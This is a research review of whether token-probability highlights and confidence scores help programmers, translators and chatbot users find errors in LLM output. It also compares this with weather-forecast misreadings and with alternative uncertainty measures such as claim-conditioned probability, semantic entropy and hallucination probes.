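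These colours had a reassuring meaning, since they seemed to connect the answer to given facts. A student could see that the numbers in a solution matched those in the question and overlook a mistake in the calculation. The red words in the medical experiment were warnings, so any reassurance there would need another explanation. It may have come from the unmarked text. If 10 of 150 words are red, a reader may treat the other 140 as approved. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring phrases in an answer, warns that readers may infer that someone has checked the parts without highlights. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it fits the rise in agreement.

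The car experiment is slight evidence against a general effect of colour. Green figures should have reassured people more than uncoloured ones, yet people who saw red and green did at least as well as those who saw red alone. But the green figures were mostly correct, so trusting them did little harm. Testing the effect of colour itself would require a group that saw the same number of highlights on randomly chosen words, and none of the three experiments on uncertainty displays had such a group.

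### What could explain the different results?

The quality of the signal is probably part of the explanation, but the ease of checking may matter as much. Suppose a model has a well-calibrated confidence of 60% in each of 100 yes-or-no answers. A reader who can't check them should accept them all, which gives 60 right answers, because rejecting them all would give only 40 and the score doesn't show which ones are wrong. In such cases, a display can improve accuracy only if it leads the reader to a check that works. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which confidence scores made people's trust better calibrated but did not improve their decisions, because people couldn't separate right from wrong outputs with similar scores.

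The three experiments fit this account reasonably well. Car buyers could check a red figure with one more query, which returned the true value. Participants in the logic experiment could not use outside sources, so they could only reconsider a question that most had got wrong the first time. Participants given medical questions could search the web, but the researchers had chosen questions that popular search engines do not readily answer. Accuracy improved only in the car experiment, where checking was easy. But the experiments also differed in their models, tasks and displays, so the comparison can't establish that easy checking caused the improvement.

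It is harder to explain why highlights lowered reliance on advice about logic but raised agreement on medical questions. People in the logic experiment had already chosen an answer, and every page with advice reminded them that red meant uncertain. The red words may have given them a reason to keep their answer. People in the medical experiment had no first answer to return to. They could also raise the threshold for highlighting until most of the red disappeared, and the almost unmarked text may have looked trustworthy. Nobody has tested either explanation directly, and the rise in agreement on medical questions was less than half a question per person and may be chance.

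## Do highlights help programmers and translators find errors?

In the main experiment on code, highlighting low-probability tokens gave programmers no measurable benefit. Highlights based on other programmers' corrections helped somewhat more, but professional translators gained little even from highlights based on human corrections. Programmers and translators are better placed to use highlights than the people in the experiments discussed earlier, because they know the subject and correct code or text for a living, and a programmer can run a program to see whether it works.

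### Early trials with translated code

Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Perfection Not Required?*, interviewed 11 software engineers at IBM about TransCoder, a model that translates code between programming languages. The engineers saw a Java function with its Python translation. The first version was plain, the second showed low-probability tokens in red, and the third added menus of alternative translations for some of the red passages. The translation contained a real logic error in a loop.

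The red tokens puzzled several engineers. One asked why the model was uncertain about a bracket, another asked why so many comments were red, and a third would have written one of the red lines with complete confidence. Many had assumed that the translator followed fixed rules, which would leave no uncertainty about a correct bracket. The menus cleared up much of the confusion by showing another way the model could have written the same passage. Two engineers found the logic error by comparing the alternatives. Others liked the idea of using the red tokens as a checklist for a large body of code. These were first impressions from one-hour interviews, without a comparison group.

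A companion paper, *Quality Estimation & Interpretability for Code Translation*, suggests the engineers were right to be puzzled. Agarwal, Talamadupula and colleagues (2020) had TransCoder translate 400 Java programs and ran the results through Pylint, a tool that warns about errors and poor style. For the 20 most common warnings, the correlation with the model's uncertainty was between −0.03 and 0.11. Some of these warnings are only about style, such as long lines, but the correlation was just 0.11 even for undefined variables, which usually make a program crash.

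*Better Together?* (2022) describes a controlled experiment in which 32 engineers produced better code when they had a machine translation to work from, even though the translation contained errors. The experiment compared working with and without AI output, so it doesn't show whether highlights help.

### Low probability compared with earlier corrections

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested highlights with thirty programmers at a large American technology company. Each programmer corrected three short programs written by Codex in 2022, with at most ten minutes per program. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on low-probability tokens, and one had highlights from the edit model, based on earlier programmers' corrections to the same code. The researchers randomised the task order and which display each program had. Participants could run their code at any time, along with unit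 tests, which compare a program's output with the right answers.

| Average result | No highlights | Low probability | Edit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

People worked significantly faster with the edit model than with the low-probability highlights (p = 0.003). They were also faster than people without highlights, but that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.066). The time limit probably hid part of the gain, since 70% of attempts reached it with no highlights or low-probability highlights, compared with 44% with the edit model. On all three tasks, people passed the most tests with the edit model and the fewest with the low-probability highlights,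 but these differences were not significant (p = 0.145). An experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate effect on accuracy.

Programmers changed most of the tokens that the edit model highlighted, but they might have changed them anyway. To check this, the researchers compared how often programmers left the same tokens unchanged with and without highlights. For the edit model's tokens, the share left unchanged was 53.5% without highlights and 35.3% with them, so the highlights did prompt extra changes. For the low-probability tokens, it was only slightly lower with highlights, at 73.9% compared with 76.8%. Programmers apparently looked at these highlights, saw nothing wrong and left the tokens as they were.

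The published averages suggest that people left roughly 87% of the tokens that the edit model did not highlight unchanged, whether or not they saw the highlights. The highlights therefore drew attention to suspicious code without noticeably discouraging changes elsewhere.

In the Base 7 task, the program had to convert a number to base 7, in which ten is written as 13. The program contained the superfluous "0" that only the edit model highlighted, and deleting it was enough for the program to pass every unit test.

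This correction did not fully fix the program, because the code also lacked a line for a special case that the tests did not cover. Highlights could not mark the missing line. Three of the nine people with the edit model submitted the incomplete correction, as did three of ten with the low-probability display and two of eleven without highlights. The mistake was about equally common in every group, but people with the edit model made it sooner, after an average of 6.84 minutes, compared with 9.05 with the low-probability display and 7.53 without highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people with the edit model may have relied too much on the highlights, though only eight people made the mistake across all three groups, which is too few to establish this.

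The edit model is close to an ideal signal because it was built from corrections to the same programs used in the experiment. Its results show what accurate highlights could achieve, but they don't show how well a tool would work on new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose training a general version on the edits that coding tools already record. Such a model would also learn to predict changes of style, and it would miss mistakes that programmers usually overlook.

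### What the programmers said about the displays

One participant remembered seeing a low-probability highlight every two or three lines and ignoring them all as noise. Another complained that they marked correct code. Participants liked the edit model's highlights more, but their average rating was still neutral. Those highlights showed where to look but not whether to delete code, add code or rewrite the whole line.

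Participants also saw several alternative designs. Most disliked a single score for the whole program, since they would still have to find the error, and one person would have discarded a program with a low score. Almost all rejected exact percentages, which they found hard to interpret and had no time to study. Several liked darker and lighter shades, which could help them decide what to check first in a long program. Many wanted an explanation of each highlight, and some asked for a slider to control how many appeared.

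Alternatives for single tokens were unpopular because typing a correction was faster than opening a menu. Participants thought alternatives for whole lines or blocks would be more useful. This fits the IBM interviews, where the helpful alternatives showed different ways to write a loop.

Some participants had trouble with the idea of uncertainty. They took a highlight to mean an error and wondered why the tool would show code it had marked as wrong. Several took unhighlighted code to be correct, which is risky when the mistake is a missing line. When participants ranked the three displays, many seem to have judged the code more than the highlights. One person ranked the low-probability display first because it had come with Python code that worked.

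### Why low probability is a poor guide to bugs

A much larger test gave results similar to those from the small sample of three programs. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, had GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 7B write solutions to programming problems. When a solution failed its tests, they had stronger models repair it with as few changes as possible, and counted every token the repair changed as faulty. In one of GPT-4o's functions, the only faulty token was the comparison sign ">=".

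Token probability distinguished faulty tokens from sound ones with an AUROC of 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.52 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance. The labels for faulty tokens are based on tests rather than people's edits, so they include bugs that a human reviewer might miss.

Gros and Devanbu also trained probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a token needs repair. The probes scored 0.74 to 0.79. A probe can use the activity of a small open model as it processes code written by GPT-4o, so it doesn't need probabilities from OpenAI. Such a probe is close to the general edit model that Vasconcelos and colleagues had in mind. But the probes scored only 0.54 to 0.60 on functions from real software projects when the training data contained no code from such projects.

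*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to "token fragility". Readers can usually understand a sentence with a wrong word, but one wrong operator can break a whole program. A few uncertain tokens may therefore decide whether a program works, and averaging entropy over all its tokens hides them. If 195 tokens have an entropy of 0.1 and five have an entropy of 2, the average is only 0.15. The paper instead averages the five highest values, which gives 2 in this example.

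This score predicted whether a program would pass its official tests, with an average AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen3-14B, 0.67 for Devstral Small and 0.59 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. It can help programmers decide which programs to check first, but it doesn't show where any bugs are.

For Qwen3-14B, the researchers also computed the score separately for code, where the AUROC was 0.716, and for comments, where it was 0.375. A value below 0.5 means that programs with more uncertain comments were more often correct, perhaps because there are many good ways to word a comment. A display that colours comments like the rest of the program, as the IBM prototype did, therefore adds misleading highlights.

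Running the program was more informative than any of these probabilities. *Code Is More Than Text* combined three uncertainty scores: token entropy, the share of ten model-written tests that the program failed, and how much ten separately written plans for the program differed. On one set of problems, the combination had an AUROC of 0.748. Removing the test score lowered this to 0.617, while removing token entropy lowered it only to 0.746.

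A coding tool could also use uncertainty without displaying it, by having the model rewrite doubtful programs. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, tried this with three small models. Average token entropy correlated only weakly to moderately with failure (0.22 to 0.42), as did a probe trained to predict semantic entropy (0.20 to 0.48). The researchers used the probe to decide when the model should rewrite a program because it added the least computation. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, rewriting lowered the share of correct programs by 3 to 10 percentage points. The published changes are all multiples of 1/31, which suggests that the test set had 31 problems and that each loss was one to three programs.

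Rewriting each program until it passed its tests raised the share of programs counted as correct by 6 to 26 percentage points. However, the same tests apparently determined which programs counted as correct, so an improvement was almost guaranteed.

### Highlights for professional translators

Unlike programmers, translators cannot run their text to check it. Sarti and colleagues recruited 42 professionals who translate from English into Italian or Dutch. Six made the corrections that the human highlights were based on, 24 took part in the main experiment, and 12 judged the results. The 24 translators corrected machine translations of social media posts and biomedical abstracts, about 6,800 words in all.

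Each translator saw either no highlights or highlights based on one of three sources: the translation model's uncertainty, a model trained to detect errors, or corrections that earlier translators had agreed on. The researchers first measured everyone's speed and spread fast and slow translators evenly across the groups, but each group had only three people per language.

The uncertainty highlights marked words whose logprobs varied between repeated runs, not words with a low probability. Before the experiment, the researchers compared several methods by average precision, roughly the share of marked words that belonged to the agreed errors, averaged over all possible thresholds. Variance scored 0.23 for Italian and 0.31 for Dutch, while plain logprobs scored 0.10 and 0.09. Random marks should score about 0.15 and 0.20 if the agreed errors covered the same share of words as of characters.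 The scores for plain logprobs are therefore suspiciously low, and the size of the gap is uncertain.

No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. Speed depended much more on the translator and the passage. Two-thirds of the translators who had highlights were slower with them on biomedical texts than they were later without them, while two-thirds were faster with them on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues think that highlights in the biomedical texts led translators to check terminology, which was slow, while those in the posts often concerned style and were quick to deal with.

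The effects on editing and quality differed between the two languages. The table shows how much text the translators changed and how many errors remained in a sample of 148 passages. The uncorrected machine translations of these passages had 150 errors in Italian and 134 in Dutch.

| Highlights | Characters changed, Italian | Characters changed, Dutch | Errors left, Italian | Errors left, Dutch |
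|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 14% | 98 | 101 |
| Model uncertainty | 13% | 11% | 119 | 84 |
| Trained error detector | 16% | 9% | 99 | 134 |
| Human corrections | 12% | 10% | 44 | 120 |

In Italian, translators in all three highlight groups edited more than those without highlights, while in Dutch they edited less. Translators who saw human highlights left by far the fewest errors in Italian, but in Dutch they left more than those without highlights. With three people per group, one unusually careful translator can change an average considerably, so these figures don't show that any kind of highlight reliably improves quality.

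The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors, such as a missing "no" and a wrong medical term. Translators without highlights corrected 44% of them, and those with highlights corrected 60% to 63%. Highlights based on model uncertainty marked all 13, yet translators who saw them left 40% uncorrected. The planted errors were probably easier for this method to detect than ordinary mistakes, because the model had not generated them itself.

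It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the highlights. One wrong acronym had no human highlight in either language, but translators who saw human highlights elsewhere corrected it more than half the time, and those without highlights never did. A highlight elsewhere in the passage may have made them look more closely, or they may have been more careful translators.

Human highlights probably helped so little because professionals disagree about what needs changing. At least two of three earlier translators had changed each highlighted passage, but the new translators changed only 37% of the highlighted characters in Italian and 26% in Dutch. (These figures are a little low because correcting a word's ending counts as changing only a few letters.) Translators without highlights changed 18% of the same characters in Italian and 28% in Dutch, so the highlights roughly doubled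 editing of these passages in Italian and had almost no effect in Dutch.

Translators also have to read every sentence, so highlights save them little searching. Some said they ignored the highlights and checked each sentence because the highlights had missed errors. Several found the highlights distracting. Most said the highlights had not influenced their editing, but the Italian groups with highlights changed more than twice as much text as the group without them. Sarti and colleagues suggest adding proposed corrections, which would at least show translators why a word was highlighted.

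### Reviewing AI-written code in 2026

The programs in the Codex experiment were a few dozen lines long at most, whereas current coding agents change many files at once. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with AI-written code, and 51% of a similar number had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. In a 1,000-line change, a highlight on every two or three lines would give these developers several hundred places to check.

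*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes Spotlight, a Meta tool that marks far fewer places and does not use token probabilities. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a proposed change and picks out the passages that most need human attention. It gives each one a severity level and the kind of explanation that programmers in the Codex experiment had asked for.

At least one of Spotlight's top five marks was in the right place in 9.8% of 208 changes with known problems, compared with 3.0% for Meta's earlier AI reviewer. A programmer who checked only those five passages would have missed the known problem in about nine changes out of ten. The score may somewhat understate Spotlight's accuracy, because the test counted only problems that human reviewers had commented on and treated any other real bug Spotlight found as a false alarm.

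In spring 2026 Meta began letting some programmers approve their own changes using Spotlight and related tools. Maddila and colleagues report no defects from these changes, but Meta later reversed 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Teams chose whether to join and used several new tools together, so these results don't show whether Spotlight's marks helped programmers find errors.

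## What do readers take a confidence display to mean?

Some of the programmers who saw highlighted code assumed that every highlight marked an error and that all other code was correct, although the colours meant neither. Percentages are even more ambiguous. Chatbot users who saw "85%" beside an answer disagreed about what it was a percentage of, and several switched between interpretations within an hour. None of their interpretations matches what a token probability measures. Most of the evidence concerns scores for whole answers, because nobody seems to have asked readers directly what coloured tokens mean.

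### Four readings of "85%"

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* and found at least four interpretations of a confidence score. The table applies them to an invented answer with 20 factual claims and "85% confident" written under it.

| Reading | What it implies about the answer | What the reader might do |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is right | Of 100 answers with this score, 85 are right | Check it if a mistake would be costly |
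| Share of the answer that is right | 17 statements are true and 3 are false | Look for the 3 false ones |
| Agreement with a source | 17 statements match the cited source, which may itself be wrong | Judge the source |
| Sign that the system has checked | The system has already verified the statements | Skip checking |

The first two readings are easy to confuse, but they imply very different numbers of errors. If the whole answer has an 85% chance of being right, it probably contains no errors. If each of its 20 statements has an independent 85% chance of being right, the answer will contain three errors on average and has only a 4% chance of containing none.

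A token probability of 85% has none of the four meanings. It applies to a single token, so it is not a share of the answer. It does not measure agreement with a source, even if the prefix contains one. The software computes it to choose the token, before there is a statement to check. The chance reading comes closest, but how close depends on the model and the task.

### What chatbot users want from a score

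Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 in March 2025, all of whom used AI at least weekly. Participants saw mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a drug's side effects, first with high confidence and then with low. The mock-ups showed confidence as labels ("high" and "low"), as percentages (85% and 30%), or through the wording of the answer. One person took the percentage to mean how accurately the answer reflected its source. Another assumed that a very confident system had double-checked its answer, so she would not need to. Several people gave conflicting descriptions in the same interview. Warren and colleagues do not report how many people held each reading, and a count from eight young participants would reveal little about the public.

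Most participants preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, but some called percentages vague because nothing explained what they referred to. Several would use the score to decide how much research to do themselves. Participants considered a confident wrong answer much more serious than a hesitant right one. One participant suggested bolding the doubtful parts, which is close to uncertainty highlighting.

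Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, compared with 59% for everyday information and 42% for role-playing and entertainment. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer, while looking for more information online was the most common. People may distrust such ratings, or they may not think to ask for them. The survey had no question about what a confidence score means, so the evidence for the competing readings still comes from the eight interviews.

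### How far a score changes people's judgement

The third part of the research was an experiment with 5,151 American adults, each of whom saw a screenshot of one chatbot conversation. The question was how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block accelerates, or what dose of the blood pressure drug labetalol to take. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one, such as a starting dose five times too high. Below the answer was one of these displays, or nothing:

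- a label with high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources, with a sentence in the answer that expressed confidence or doubt

Right and wrong answers both appeared with high and with low confidence, so the score gave no information about whether an answer was right. The experiment therefore measured only how strongly people responded to the score.

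Readers responded weakly to the confidence display. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means "partially accurate" and 4 means "mostly accurate", they rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The difference between right and wrong answers was almost exactly the same (3.78 against 3.63). On average, readers rated even low-confidence answers as more than partially accurate.

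Someone who read 30% as the chance of being right should have concluded that the answer was probably wrong. The published averages combine all four confidence displays, so they don't show separate results for people who saw 30%. However, the effect of high or low confidence did not differ significantly between displays. Either few people read the score as a chance of being right, or they gave it little weight compared with their own opinion of the answer. The experiment didn't measure what people thought the score meant, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

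Participants rated their trust in the chatbot and their overall impression of it before and after learning whether the answer was right. The table shows each factor's effect as partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation between people that the factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside.

| Factor | Trust, before | Trust, after | Impression, before | Impression, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
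| Type of display | 0.3% | not significant | 0.4% | not significant |
| Right or wrong answer | 0.2% | 48.5% | 0.3% | 59.1% |
| Topic | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Before people knew the correct answer, they trusted the chatbot slightly more when it showed a confidence label than when it showed a percentage (by 0.13 standard deviations), although the interviewees had mostly preferred percentages. No display changed trust significantly compared with a plain answer.

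Once people were told whether the answer was right, that affected their trust more than anything else. Average trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The displays no longer mattered, which is hardly surprising, because a hint is no use to someone who already knows the answer. Chatbot users are seldom told whether an answer is right, so the ratings people gave before they were told are the better guide to ordinary use.

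Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after high confidence and by 0.41 after low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors damage trust most and that cautious scores may be preferable. But the effect is small, and part of it may arise because people who saw high confidence started from a higher rating.

Before learning whether the chatbot's answer was right, people trusted it less on the dose of a drug, labetalol, than on gardening (by 0.25 standard deviations) or physics (by 0.15), whatever confidence was displayed. Some of this scepticism remained after they found out. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators worked less well for medical topics, but their published analyses found no significant interaction between confidence level and topic, so there is no good evidence that people responded less to the score on medical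 answers. Each topic had only one question, so the lower trust may be due more to the labetalol question than to medicine in general.

All these displays gave one score, label or sentence for a whole answer, so the results apply to coloured tokens only by analogy. Colours could have a stronger effect because they show readers where to check, or a weaker one because readers have to combine dozens of marks into one judgement. The participants also had nothing to decide and no way to check the answer.

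### Thirty percent of what?

Weather forecasters had to deal with misread probabilities long before chatbots existed. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in New York and four European cities what that forecast meant. The choices were: rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, rain for 30% of the time, or rain in 30% of the region. Meteorologists mean the first, that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 out of 10 cases. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this answer, but only between a fifth and a third of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens did. The most common answer in all four European cities was that it would rain for 30% of the time.

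Most people understood what 30% is but misunderstood what it was a percentage of. Gigerenzer and colleagues call this missing information the reference class, the set of cases that a percentage refers to. In their other example, a psychiatrist told patients that Prozac gave them a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients had such problems, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of their sexual encounters.

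Some people misread the forecast in much the same way as others misread confidence scores. Someone who expects rain for 30% of the time is certain that it will rain and unsure only about when. Similarly, someone who thinks 85% of an answer is right is certain that it contains errors. A few people in New York and Berlin thought the forecast meant that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain, much as some interviewees took confidence to mean agreement among sources.

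How many people choose each reading depends on the options they are given. In a 1980 study that Gigerenzer and colleagues discuss, 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, saw the options about time and area alongside two longer, more carefully worded ones. Only 3% chose the time option and 3% the area option, but most still mistook the percentage for the chance of rain somewhere in the forecast area, when it was the chance at any one point.

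To interpret a token probability, a reader also needs to know the event and the reference class. The event is that the model writes this token, and the reference class is repeated draws after the same prefix. A reader who sees 96% on a date will more naturally take the event to be that the date is right, which makes the reference class this model's answers to similar questions at similar scores. The percentage of those answers that are right may be very different from the token probability, as it was for GPT-3.5 on the medical exam questions.

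A misreading doesn't always lead to a bad decision. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked how high the chance of rain had to be before people took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer varied little, from 56% among those who had chosen days to 54% for time and 51% for region. A reader who uses red words only as a prompt to look something up may also do well enough without knowing what the probability refers to. The misreading matters more when it suggests the opposite of what the correct reading would, as when someone skips checking because the system seems to have done it.

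People seem to learn little about what a chance of rain means from seeing such forecasts often. Dutch forecasts had included chances of rain since 1975, yet most people in Amsterdam still chose the wrong meaning in 2002. Across all five cities, people who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives chose the days reading only slightly more often (a correlation of 0.2). The US media had published these percentages since 1965, but the psychologist Susan Joslyn still described the same confusion over time and area in the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009).

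### Would a legend or a short lesson help?

Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed, but did not test, adding a short explanation to each rain forecast. For a 30% chance of rain, the explanation would be that the percentage does not refer to the time, area or amount of rain, and that rain follows 3 out of 10 such forecasts. A similar legend for coloured tokens might be: "The model would write this word here in 85 of 100 attempts. This is not the chance that the statement is true."

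A careless legend can make readers more likely to misinterpret a probability. The Dutch weather institute's website explained a 10–30% chance of rain as "almost nowhere" and 70–90% as "in almost all the regions", which taught people the wrong reference class. LLM-FACETS, the auditing tool, has a similar flaw. Lucas and colleagues call its five colours "confidence tiers" and label every probability of 0.8 or more "very high". This legend labels most of the false surname "Shuttleworth" as very high confidence, which an auditor will naturally take to mean confidence in the name.

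Confidence displays that use words instead of numbers are still ambiguous. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which people assigned widely varying numbers to the same expression of probability. For one word, some people chose values near zero and others chose values near 50%. A legend that labels a colour "unlikely" would therefore still leave readers with different ideas of the risk.

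Research on other kinds of prediction has found mixed results on how well people use uncertainty information. Prabhudesai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Uncertainty*, gave 17 non-specialists a hypothetical house-price task and compared an interactive chart, a model's predictions alone, and those predictions with uncertainty information. According to the summary in Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, the uncertainty information led people to reason more deliberately, which reduced overreliance. This was a small qualitative study, so it shows how some people reacted but not how often others would. The uncertainty information was also easier to interpret than token colours, because it concerned the price, which is the quantity the reader wants to know.

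Rollwagen and colleagues' own experiment shows that an explanation can fail even then. Sixteen hospital staff, most of them experienced shift planners, used forecasts of how many nurses a ward would need and how many would be absent. A dark line showed the forecast and a lighter band around it showed its uncertainty. A note behind an information button explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

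When the researchers asked on which days the uncertainty was lowest or highest, many participants pointed to the bottom or top of the band instead of comparing its width across days. Their answers scored 0.38 and 0.31 on average, where 1 means naming all the right days and no others. On questions about the forecast itself, the same people scored between 0.70 and 0.94 with the same display. The bands lowered participants' confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and one participant asked what to do with the uncertainty.

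Participants still made these mistakes after reading the note. But everyone who saw the bands could open the note, so the experiment doesn't show how much it helped. In some earlier studies, people understood similar bands without an explanation, which suggests that understanding depends heavily on the audience and on how the bands are drawn.

There seems to be no published test of whether a legend or short training corrects misreadings of token colours. Bo and colleagues reminded everyone who saw highlights that red meant uncertain, so they had no comparison group without the reminder. Villavicencio and colleagues gave all their participants a tutorial with comprehension questions, but people still commented afterwards that they did not understand where the scores came from. The groups with uncertainty displays also did not rate the system as significantly more transparent than the group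 without one. Researchers could model a direct test on the rain survey, showing people the same coloured answer with and without a legend and asking them to choose between several possible meanings of a red word.

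## Would another measure of uncertainty serve readers better?

Several other measures separate true statements from false ones better than token probabilities do, but it is much less certain that seeing them helps readers make better judgements. Among these measures, claim-conditioned probability corrects the token probabilities, semantic entropy compares several answers to the same question, and probes use the model's internal activity.

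### Removing the uncertainty about wording

Claim-conditioned probability, or CCP, keeps the part of a token distribution that concerns the fact and discards the parts that concern wording or the choice of what to mention. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, the software takes the ten most probable candidates for each word and puts each one in the word's place. A small classifier then compares the changed text with the original. If the changed text implies the original, the candidate has the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, the candidate is a rival version of the same claim. If it does neither, it belongs to a different claim and drops out of the calculation:

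CCP = Σ P(same meaning) / [Σ P(same meaning) + Σ P(contradiction)]

Suppose a model writes "She studied film", and the candidates after "studied" have these invented probabilities:

| Candidate | Probability | Compared with "She studied film" |
|---|---|---|
| film | 0.40 | Same meaning |
| cinema | 0.20 | Same meaning |
| law | 0.10 | Contradiction |
| abroad | 0.30 | Neither |

The CCP of "film" is 0.60 / 0.70, or about 86%, although its token probability is 40%. The remaining doubt comes entirely from "law". In the earlier example with three names for the United States, the CCP would be 100%, while the minor poet's date of death would stay at 40%, because the other dates contradict it. The end date of *The Office* would also stay at 40%, so CCP doesn't distinguish an ambiguous question from missing knowledge.

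The CCP of a claim is the product of its words' CCPs, with words such as "the" always counted as 1. Because the method scores whole words, certainty about the last two pieces of "Shuttleworth" could not obscure uncertainty about the first. In a generated biography of Madonna, CCP flagged an incorrect number of awards, while the ordinary probabilities flagged a true claim.

The researchers tested the method on biographies of 100 famous people. For four models writing in English, CCP had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.71, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for the best score based on ordinary token probabilities. The labels came from an automatic fact-checker with access to Wikipedia, which was right only 77% of the time. On 100 claims that people checked by hand, CCP scored 0.78, token entropy 0.69 and the automatic fact-checker 0.72. That is a good result for a method that uses no outside sources, though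 100 claims are too few to be sure of the ranking. For GPT-4 writing in Arabic, CCP was barely better than the product of token probabilities (0.56 against 0.55).

CCP added 3% to 8% to the running time, not counting the time GPT-4 took to split the text into claims. It also needs the probabilities of several alternatives for each word. Its accuracy levelled off at about eight alternatives and was slightly lower with five, the most that OpenAI returned at the time.

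### Comparing several answers

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) focus on wrong answers that vary arbitrarily between attempts, which they call confabulations. When they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein variant, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

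Their method draws ten answers to the same question and sorts them into groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

Here P(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the groups add up to 1. A simpler version replaces P(c) with the share of the ten answers in group c. It works about as well and needs only the text of the answers, so developers can use it with models that return no probabilities.

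In the Sydney Harbour Bridge example, the sentence "It opened in 1932" had a probability of only 15%, and the word "in" had 50%. Suppose the model answers the question ten times, always giving 1932 but wording the sentence differently each time. The entropy of the ten wordings is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which looks like high uncertainty. But all ten answers have the same meaning, so they belong to one group and the semantic entropy is 0. If the model instead dates the minor poet's death to 1871 four times, 1874 three times and 1869 three times, the semantic entropy is 1.57 bits, however it words the answers.

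The result depends on how well the answers are grouped. Suppose three of the ten answers about the bridge give the full date, 19 March 1932. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the answers form two groups and the semantic entropy rises to 0.88 bits, although no answer contradicts another. Farquhar and colleagues report a real case in which a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998.

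Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that treated every wording as a different answer. These answers were single sentences. For longer texts, a model split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and answered every question three more times. This method also worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true, but it takes many extra requests for one paragraph.

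### Probes on the model's internal activity

Probes like those that Gros and Devanbu trained to find faulty code can also look for false statements. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to recognise invented names, dates, citations and similar details. They had models write long, detailed answers to thousands of questions. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each detail and labelled it as supported or not. From these labels, the probe learned to compute a score for each token:

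pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is a long list of numbers describing the model's internal state at token i, in a layer near the end of the network. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A name or date gets the highest score among its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them, such as the last two digits of a year. A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's layers.

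The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. The probes had seen no medical or mathematical questions of this kind in training.

| Answers | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, factual | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long, medical | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short, trivia | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

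In Obeso and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy did no better than token entropy on factual questions, contrary to what Farquhar and colleagues had found. Obeso and colleagues had to adapt the method for the long answers, which may have weakened it. For the trivia questions, they measured token entropy only on the name or date that answered the question, while Farquhar and colleagues had compared whole sentences. Leaving out the other words probably removes much of the uncertainty about wording without extra computation. If so, a designer who can tell which words carry the answer may gain as much from scoring only those words as from sampling ten answers.

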